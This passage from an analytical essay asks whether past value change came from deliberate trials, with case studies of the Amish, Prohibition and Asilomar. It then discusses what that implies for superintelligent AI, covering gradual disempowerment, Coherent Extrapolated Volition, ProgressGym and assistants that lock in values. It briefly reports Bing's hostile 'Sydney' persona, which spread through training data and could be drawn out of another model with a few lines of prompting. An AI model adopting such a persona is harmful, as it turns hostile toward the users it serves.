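These trials always test the device. In *Amish Technology*, Wetmore (2007) explains that the Amish want every technology to reinforce values such as humility, equality and simplicity. They asked whether the telephone was bad for a close community, not whether a close community was worth giving up the telephone for. The ban is still value adaptation because it changed what the group permitted, but it faces the old objection to Dewey's ice cream example, that the trial tests only the means to an end.

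Members who doubt the community's core values can leave, and Amish children choose for themselves whether to be baptized, usually in their late teens or early twenties. This tests those values to some extent, but not very fairly. Ems notes that Amish children get relatively little formal education, that the community strictly enforces gender roles, and that shunning can be devastating for people the church expels. Children also have no vote on the rules they grow up under. Williams's worry about acceptance produced by power applies here, even though a church district has little power and its members mostly mean well.

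The Amish also reject some things without trying them. They were suspicious of the internet from the start because they associated it with television and cinema. Other bans have outlasted the reasons for them. Early objections to tractors included their weight, their price and their clumsiness in small fields. By about 1940 manufacturers had fixed most of these problems, but the Lancaster Amish still did not allow tractors for field work.

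The Amish have an advantage that most societies lack, because they can watch what a technology does to their neighbours before deciding about it. UnHerd quotes Wetmore's remark that the Amish "use us as an experiment". The comparison is imperfect, since the neighbours differ from the Amish in many other ways, but it is more than the British had when they ended slavery everywhere in the West Indies at once.

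### Prohibition as an experiment

The Eighteenth Amendment to the American Constitution banned the making, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor from January 1920 until the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933. People called Prohibition an experiment at the time. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), published in a British journal, argued that Britain should watch the results of "the great experiment". When Herbert Hoover accepted the Republican nomination for president in 1928, he opposed repeal but proposed an investigation into the facts and causes of the abuses.

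The people who brought about Prohibition did not think of it as a trial. *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991) quotes the preacher Billy Sunday, who told a crowd of 10,000 on Prohibition's first night that slums would soon be a memory and that prisons would become factories. These predictions could at least be proved wrong. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, expected habitual drinkers to die off while a new generation grew up sober, according to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*. It would have taken several decades to tell whether that plan had failed.

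The law was also about as hard to reverse as an American law can be. No amendment had ever been repealed, and repeal required a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 36 of the 48 states, so any thirteen states could block it.

Reformers ran smaller trials before the national ban on alcohol. For most of a century they tried self-help, mutual support and medical treatment, and found them inadequate. Many towns and states then banned the sale of alcohol. But a number of these laws still let people order drink by post and consume it at home, so voters could learn little from them about a national ban that would cut off the supply.

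### What happened to drinking

Americans drank less under Prohibition, but nobody knows exactly how much less, because illegal sales went unrecorded. Levine and Reinarman put consumption at 2.4 gallons of pure alcohol a year per person aged fifteen or over in 1915, and 1.5 gallons in 1930, a fall of nearly 40%. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites a lower estimate of about 20%. Beer consumption fell by about 70%, since beer is bulky and hard to hide, while people drank more wine and slightly more spirits. Deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness dropped steeply, though part of the drop came before 1920. Both later rose but generally stayed below their earlier peaks.

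Australia regulated alcohol without banning it, and its deaths from cirrhosis fell from about 9 per 100,000 people in 1912 to fewer than 4 in 1933. In the United States, consumption in 1935, two years after repeal, was only 1.5 gallons, and it did not return to its 1915 level until the end of the 1960s. Poverty may explain some of the low consumption in 1935, but not in the 1950s. So Prohibition probably reduced drinking, but it looks as though regulation could have done much the same without the smuggling, the poisonous liquor and the crowded courts.

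### Why Congress changed its mind

Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition*, argue that Congress repealed Prohibition to raise tax revenue. Before the First World War, liquor taxes had provided about a third of federal revenue for decades. Congress could afford to lose them only after the new income tax had proved successful, and by 1918 it brought in almost two-thirds of federal revenue. During the Depression, income tax receipts fell by 60% between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal in order to raise "a proper and needed revenue", and a leader of the repeal campaign in the House said in 1934 that without this argument repeal would have taken at least ten more years. By 1936 liquor taxes provided 13% of federal revenue.

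Their best argument is that laws often stay on the books after they fail. When they wrote in 1994, several states still had laws against adultery that people ignored and the police did not enforce. Congress could also have kept Prohibition and stopped paying for enforcement, but then it could not have taxed the liquor.

Levine and Reinarman give more weight to wealthy opponents of Prohibition. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, led by the industrialist Pierre du Pont and other business leaders, took over the campaign for repeal in 1926. Some of these men hoped that liquor taxes would spare them income tax, though rates eventually fell for most taxpayers but not for the very rich. They also worried that people who broke one law every weekend would lose respect for other laws, including those that protected property. With food riots in the cities, some thought that legal beer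 would calm the workers. Levine and Reinarman think that repeal would have come eventually, but that the Association sped it up.

If Prohibition had emptied the prisons and cleared the slums, as Billy Sunday predicted, the Treasury would have been just as short of money in 1932, but it would have been very hard to persuade 36 states to bring back the saloon. Prohibition's bad results therefore seem to have been necessary for repeal. They were not sufficient, at least not by 1933, since most of them had been plain for years while few people called for outright repeal. The Depression largely determined when repeal came, and it gave rich opponents of Prohibition a better argument than before.

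Prohibition also taught people about their values. Many middle-class voters had supported it to control other people's drinking and had not expected it to interfere with their own. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* cites a later commission's finding that many Americans experienced the ban as an intolerable loss of personal freedom, even though problem drinking had declined. They had presumably valued freedom all along, but living under the ban taught them how much they minded losing it. A federal commission told Congress in 1931 that workers also complained that the rich could usually get pure liquor while the poor risked poison.

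Americans drank less under Prohibition, but most people now believe it failed because they went on drinking as before. Anyone who uses the case to show that bans never change behaviour is mistaken.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and to copy the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

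In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

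The usual explanation for the relaxation is that the feared harms did not appear. Their absence alone is fairly weak evidence of safety, because the guidelines still banned the most worrying experiments or confined them to a few laboratories. But scientists also tested the fear directly, in an experiment that could have confirmed it. Government researchers put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial interests and fear of foreign competition also helped to loosen the rules.

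It is harder to say that anyone learned about values. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting by telling participants that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. Critics such as Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that the scientists had reduced a broad question to one of laboratory safety, leaving out whether people should redesign living things, who would profit and who should decide. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

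The organisers could fairly defend their agenda by saying that they had less than four days, that safety was urgent, and that altering human genes was still speculative. But the results did not answer the questions left off the agenda. The finding that some mice stayed healthy gave people who thought it wrong to patent a living organism no reason to change their minds.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most without scientific training, to review them. The panel questioned experts for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Because the residents were among those who would have suffered from an accident, this came closer to Anderson's idea of a shared experiment, though they too were deciding mainly about safety.

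### What made the trials possible

| | Amish home telephones | Prohibition | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation that could fail | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Limited or reversible | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Results gathered, also from those affected | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Verdict depended on results | Probably | Partly | Mostly |
| Verdict kept and passed on | Yes | Yes, but inaccurately | Yes |

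Small numbers helped the Amish and the biologists. In a district of twenty households, a woman who overhears gossip about herself can bring it to a meeting that can act on it. In 1975 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and many of them depended on the same funder. Congress could also act, but it heard about the effects of Prohibition through commissions, lobbyists and newspapers, and repeal required the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

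The biologists could reverse course easily, losing some months of work. The Amish could take out their telephones in an afternoon, though the quarrel over them did much more harm. Prohibition closed some 1,300 breweries, and most never reopened. Sometimes reversibility is undesirable. Keeping the option of reversing British emancipation would have left people's freedom in doubt.

Agreement about aims may matter most. The biologists all wanted to avoid starting an epidemic, and the Amish all wanted a close community, so both groups knew what a bad result would look like. Americans in the 1920s disagreed about whether an ordinary glass of beer was harmful, so they also disagreed about whether a 70% fall in beer drinking was a success or an outrage, and no further measurement could have settled that dispute.

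This condition also limits what such trials can show. People who agree on their aims can test whether a practice achieves them, but such a test takes the aims for granted. A trial might teach people something about values if they disagree about the aims, but then they are unlikely to agree on what it taught them. Of the three trials, Prohibition came closest to teaching people something about values, but it was also the worst run.

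Large societies seldom meet all these conditions on a moral question. Stockholm's congestion trial met several of them, but it concerned a road charge in a single city. Nobody has counted how many changes in values began with a deliberate trial, and famous cases are a poor guide because people remember them partly for being deliberate. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 changes in values began as deliberate trials. If historians write about half of those, because they leave minutes and reports, and about one in fifty of the rest, the books will contain 10 deliberate cases and about 20 others. A reader would conclude that a third of all changes were deliberate, instead of 2%.

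There is also some bias towards undercounting trials, because small ones that end quickly leave few traces. An Amish district that tries a gadget for a winter and drops it writes nothing down, and the same must have been true of many villages, workshops and congregations whose members could not write. They may have run many trials historians will never hear of, though probably few that changed the values of a whole country.

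## What the skeptical view implies for superintelligent AI

Suppose the skeptics are right about most of this history, and the Amish, the biologists at Asilomar and a few others are exceptions. One might conclude that superintelligent AI poses no special danger to our moral development. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Societies did not usually change their values by trying things and judging the results.
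2. So no reliable process was improving their values.
3. So superintelligent AI has no such process to disrupt.
4. So if AI makes values change much faster, we lose nothing that slow change gave us.

The skeptics have a good case for the first claim, which defeats the original version of the contrast argument. But the second claim does not follow from the first, because a process can be reliable even if nobody intends it. The fourth does not follow from the third either, since slow change may have protected people without improving their values. Even if all four claims were true, they might give us more reason to worry about AI.

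### Reliable by accident

The café kitchens became cleaner without anyone running a trial, and skeptics would have to show that nothing similar happened to moral values. Slavery and serfdom are good evidence that selection among cultures did not make values just, but that selection may have kept them from becoming worse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defends this weaker claim. It describes ideas, practices and values as living on human hosts. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But all of them have needed people to keep them going, so a practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The paper calls this a guardrail, though far from a perfect one, and does not argue that the surviving values were good.

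The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Their rule wasn't wicked, but their decline shows that a way of life depends on a supply of people. If AI systems could run the services, write the hymns and pass the doctrine on to other AI systems, even a creed much nastier than the Shakers' could outlive its last human member.

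A small example of this has already happened. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was minor, and people did most of the spreading. But Sydney lasted partly because machines could easily reproduce it, whether or not it benefited anyone.

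AI could also weaken the feedback from discontent that Railton described, which works only if those in charge need the people who are unhappy. A weavers' strike, for example, reduces a mill's output only if the looms need weavers. Kulveit and colleagues apply this to governments, which have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and so have had reasons to educate them and give them a say. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have fewer such reasons, and even if people complained as much as before, it would lose little by ignoring them.

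Hanson would answer that selection among cultures had largely stopped working before AI arrived. If so, AI cannot take much of it away. But employers and governments still need people, and AI could remove that safeguard. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, workers would keep some of their power. That is a fair point, but AI progress has shown little sign of stopping.

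### What slowness did by itself

Slow change can protect people who have no plan to learn anything. Suppose that new options keep appearing, and that if one of them is a mistake, the harm takes 30 years to show. The number in use whose effects nobody knows yet is

untested options = new options per year × years until harm shows.

If one new option appears each decade, about three are untested at any time, and that number rises to about 300 if ten appear each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of technological progress happening in a decade, which would raise the rate from one option a decade to one a year and leave about 30 untested.

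If one option in ten is seriously harmful, a society at the old pace will usually have no undiscovered mistake of this kind, and occasionally one. At ten options a year, it will have about thirty, and each will be harder to identify. If young adults turn out unusually lonely, people can look into every change since they were born if there have been only three, but this is much harder with 300. Two harmless changes may also do damage in combination, and 300 options make 44,850 pairs, compared with three pairs for three options.

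Slow change also kept many mistakes local and reversible. The telephone reached Lancaster County one farm at a time, and when the Amish took it out of their homes, most adults could remember living without it. An update to an AI assistant, by contrast, can reach all its users on the same afternoon. If everyone adopts a change at once, nobody can compare themselves with a neighbour who hasn't, and after a while few people may know how to manage without it.

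Kulveit and colleagues describe a related protection, which they call cultural "antibodies". Over the past few decades people slowly became warier of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. Most people learned about spam by being annoyed or cheated, and nobody introduced it as a trial. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler dangers, such as very convincing propaganda bots and enchanting artificial partners, faster than people can become wary of them.

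AI might speed up the discovery of harm as well. If ten new options arrive each year, people would have to find the harm in each within about sixteen weeks to keep the number of untested options at three. This seems possible for some harms, since AI could search medical records for an unusual illness as soon as the first patients reported it. But nobody can observe how a childhood spent with an AI companion affects a marriage at thirty until the child is thirty. A superintelligent AI might predict the effect, but checking the first such prediction would take thirty years.

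Skeptics could fairly reply that slowness also protected bad arrangements. The calculation covers only new options, and by 1800 slavery was thousands of years old. Its harm was obvious to anyone who looked, and each year of delay kept hundreds of thousands of people in the British West Indies enslaved. Slow change is valuable when the existing arrangement is tolerable and mistakes take long to show, but it mostly prolongs the harm when the existing arrangement is already a disaster.

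The calculation also assumes that people will recognise the harm when it appears. If they have got used to it by then, they will never count it as a mistake, however slowly things change. If one option in ten is a serious mistake, a society that adopts one option a decade would acquire one such harm in a century, and one that adopts ten a year would acquire a hundred. So slow societies would have had fewer mistakes to live with even if they never corrected any.

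### Powerful machines with unchecked values

If the skeptical view is right, our values came mainly from chance, habit and the interests of the powerful, and were never tested to see whether they were good. That gives us more reason to expect groundless prejudices among the values we take for granted. A landlord with such a prejudice can turn away a few tenants a year. If most landlords use the same AI to choose tenants, and it has learned the prejudice from them, the people it rejects may have nowhere to live.

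Much technical work on AI assumes that AI systems should act on human preferences. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad separate the technical problem of making AI act on a given set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. They think the normative problem has received relatively little attention. Evolutionary debunking is the argument that if evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, we have less reason to think they are true. One can make a similar argument about beliefs people hold because a motorists' club paid for their school lessons.

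The skeptical view, that values only drift, is about what causes values to change. It doesn't imply that no values are better than others, or that there is nothing to be alarmed about. A person can believe both that slavery was wrong and that it ended largely by luck. Even someone who thinks no values are objectively better will still care about some things, and may not want AI to discard them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, has a more pessimistic version of this worry. He thinks many alignment researchers imagine that other people are like moral philosophers, who suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way out. He believes most people instead use morality to compete for status, an idea he takes from the journalist Will Storr. Storr cites a study of 11,672 American organ donations, of which only 31 were anonymous.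 This is weak evidence, because many living donors give a kidney to a relative, who would almost certainly know the donor's identity. Part of Dai is more afraid of some futures in which AI does what people want than of an AI that kills everyone.

In one of his examples, people ask a well-behaved AI to help them become more moral, by which they mean they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. A helpful AI would give them certainty, and it would then be very hard for anyone to change their minds.

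One critic replied that Dai had drawn too sharp a line between philosophers and other people. The critic said that philosophers also compete for status, but in a group that awards it for different things. Dai agreed and said this gave him another worry, that AI advisers could disrupt the philosophers' competition too.

The same critic argued that people's real values are largely genetic and hardly change, and that status determines only which values they pretend to have. An AI that served people's real values could give each person a private utopia, in which nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. Dai asked why people would agree to that condition if a large group wanted to punish someone. The critic proposed that the AI bargain on everyone's behalf, and admitted that under one standard bargaining rule a notorious person might get something better than death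 but worse than a private utopia. The critic preferred a rule that does more for whoever gains least. People would also have an incentive to lie about what they wanted, and the critic had only a partial solution.

If this critic is right about human nature, the history of moral opinion is mostly a history of what people found it useful to say, and it matters less whether they learned. But this is hard to reconcile with, for example, the early Quaker opponents of slavery, who gave up a good deal for unpopular views. Dai's picture does not fit them well either, unless they valued their standing among other Quakers more than what they lost. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that many people would rather feel certain than find out whether they are wrong, which is supported by plenty of evidence.

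### What people would want if they knew more

One response is to give AI the values that people would have after learning and thinking more. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him much. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

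One of his reasons was that humanity's moral ideas had "improved greatly over the last few thousand years". He wanted the AI to continue this growth until it found the practices that would horrify us later, as slavery does now. The essay *Value evolution* explains why the proposal is attractive. People tend to assume that morality has improved over time because we became smarter and revised our values as we understood more. The skeptical view rejects that explanation and casts doubt on the improvement itself.

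Critics have asked whether the AI would reach similar results if it started from the values of Archimedes instead of those of a modern American. Given enough knowledge and time, Archimedes might come to agree with us if the values of ancient Syracuse turned into ours through learning. But if the change was drift, he could just as well reach different values.

Yudkowsky's proposal can survive this objection because the AI would work out what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, rather than just extrapolating from how values changed between Archimedes' time and ours. It could get this right even if nobody in history had ever learned from a mistake. If the skeptics are right, we lose only a reason for optimism, because without a long record of people's values improving as they learned more, we have less reason to expect further learning to improve them.

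The danger depends on which skeptical explanation is right. If values drift at random, people's extrapolated wishes should scatter in many directions, and the AI Yudkowsky proposed would mostly leave things alone. He wanted it to do less where wishes were unpredictable, to be more cautious about a distant "yes" than a distant "no", and to stop and call a programmer if the results became too chaotic. Later in the same essay, he was no longer sure that all these rules belonged in the starting design.

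Habituation would be worse, because it can move everyone in the same direction. Suppose nearly everyone would get used to some cruelty after another fifty imagined years together. Their wishes would then agree, and the AI would treat this agreement as permission. Yudkowsky did allow for leaving out influences that people would not want to count, such as trashy television. But people who have got used to something rarely think habit is why they accept it, so they might not ask the AI to leave out the effect of habit.

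### Teaching AI from nine centuries of books

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to get AI to learn moral progress from history. They feared that models trained on today's opinions would reinforce those opinions and so hold people back. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained a small and a large language model on each century's text, making 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They used 5,104 questions to measure each model's values along 19 dimensions.

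They then tested whether AI systems could keep up with values as they changed from century to century, predict later values from earlier ones, and interact with simulated people without slowing their progress. Some systems were retrained on each century's values, and others on values projected forward from the past trend.

On the prediction task, the outcome depended on which of two common methods Qiu and colleagues used to train the systems on human preferences. With one method, the best projection scored 29.5, and the best system that only followed current values scored 23.3. With the other, following current values did slightly better than projecting, at 31.7 against 31.3. If values moved at random, the present would be the best guide to the future, so the second result roughly fits random drift and the first does not. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

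A bigger difficulty is how Qiu and colleagues scored progress. For each of the nine centuries, they took the AI's similarity to the closest model from that century or any later one, and added up the results. An AI that exactly matched the 21st-century model would get full marks nine times, while one that matched the 13th-century model would get them once. The formula therefore builds in the assumption that later values are better, even though they describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because they did not decide in advance which direction progress takes. If the centuries were put in reverse order, the same formula would give the highest score to an AI that matched the 13th-century model.

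Karnofsky, in *“Moral progress” vs. the simple passage of time*, describes a similar objection from his readers. He had written about trying to make ethical decisions that would look better after a great deal of moral progress, and they asked why they should care what future generations thought, since those generations would merely have different views. The same question applies to an AI that did well in *ProgressGym*. It would have learned something valuable if past changes in values were mostly learning, but if they were mostly drift, it would only have learned to follow changes in opinion.

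The models are also doubtful substitutes for people of the past. The texts are almost entirely in English, and the models for different centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because basic morality has been fairly stable. But they built every model on Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so some modern opinions may have carried over into the "medieval" ones. They acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. They also point out that new moral concepts seem to have driven much of past progress, and that it is much less clear how a system could learn to predict these from old trends.

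### A change of mind or a tired afternoon

Even over two weeks, it is hard to tell whether someone has learned something. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session.

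On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice was difficult. Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent reasoning changed most than for the most stable people, depending on the type of model. In three of four tests, the predictions for these changeable people also got worse the further they were from the choices used in training.

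Many people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Suppose a woman weighs all eight facts on the first day but a week later looks only at the years of life to be gained. She may have worked out what really matters to her, or she may be tired of reading the list. An AI meant to act on her values should follow the change only in the first case, but her choices would look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to find out people's reasons. That would help, though perhaps only to a limited extent. In Stockholm, many people forgot that they had ever opposed the congestion charge, so they could hardly have explained why they changed their minds.

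### Assistants that hold people to their old values

AI could also make people's values change too slowly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), presents a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each person has a set of values, which the assistant estimates from the person's past. Experience pulls people towards the values that would best suit current conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate.

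If conditions change at a steady rate, and we leave out friends and random exploration, a person will lag behind them by

(1/w)(1 + α/λ) steps.

w is how fast people learn from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. With w at 0.05, people without an assistant are 20 steps behind. With the model's usual settings of 0.1 for both α and λ, they are 40 steps behind. Raising α to 0.5 puts them 120 steps behind, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings the lag back to 40.

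Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in their formula it stands for the assistant's influence on its user. An assistant could serve someone's values faithfully without having much influence on them, so the conclusion that stronger alignment leaves people worse off is less surprising than it sounds.

People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, which creates what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, very large change in conditions, people with a weak assistant soon adapted, while those with a strong one remained badly adapted but kept using it heavily because they and their assistants still agreed.

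The lag can also slow a whole society, since laws and institutions partly follow what people value. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn from experience, conditions in the model change at half the speed they would otherwise. With assistants at the usual settings, this falls to a third, and with α at 0.5, to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

This kind of lock-in can happen alongside the rapid change that the contrast argument predicts. If AI made conditions change ten times as fast and doubled the lag from 20 steps to 40, people's values would be twenty times as far from the ones that suited their conditions.

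But the model treats the values that suit current conditions as the right ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish adaptive from harmful drift. If a new government began rewarding people for informing on their neighbours, people 120 steps behind would behave better than those only 20 behind. Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that reduce their influence when their users fall out of step, but here such assistants would encourage people to become informers. Whether an assistant should hold its user back therefore depends on whether society is learning or going wrong, which is what the historical dispute is about. The model also leaves out births and deaths, although on many issues public opinion has changed mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

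### What to preserve and what to build

People who worry about AI and moral change could try to preserve the old process, preserve only its safeguards, or build a better process. These aims would lead to quite different policies on AI tutors for children, for example. To preserve the old process, a country would introduce the tutors about as slowly as it once introduced new kinds of school, so that parents and teachers had time to see the results. To preserve only the safeguards, it could move faster, but would start in a few districts and keep ordinary schools open elsewhere. To build a better process, it would choose at random which districts get the tutors, survey pupils as well as teachers, and agree in advance what would count as failure.

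Each explanation of past change gives some support to one or more of these aims:

| If values changed mainly through | Aim it supports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | Preserve the old process | It may be too slow for options that arrive quickly |
| Selection | Preserve the process where it still works, and its safeguards elsewhere | Hanson thinks it stopped working before AI |
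| Drift | Build a better process | People disagree about what "better" means |
| Habituation | Preserve the safeguards, especially ways to go back | People who are used to something may not want to go back |
| The interests of the powerful | Preserve people's power to refuse, and build a process they share | The powerful may design it to suit themselves |

The safeguards have the broadest support, because they are useful even if nobody in the past learned anything. They also have drawbacks under every explanation. A rule that keeps the number of untested options small would delay good options along with bad ones and would do nothing about existing harmful practices.

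The skeptical view supports building a better process more strongly than the contrast argument does. Protecting the way societies used to learn makes sense if they learned well, but if they learned badly, it would preserve their bad habits. AI might make good trials easier. It could interview every pupil in a district instead of a sample, keep the results where the next government could find them, and notice some harms years earlier than people would.

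It could not supply the agreement about aims that helped the Amish and the biologists. Someone would still have to decide whether a quieter child was a success or a failure, and a company that sells AI tutors should not be the one to decide. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that descriptions of human values become dangerous when they stop changing in response to the process they govern, which is a reason not to make any such decision permanent. A better process would therefore have to let people change it, including people who had grown up with AI tutors and did not like how they themselves had turned out.
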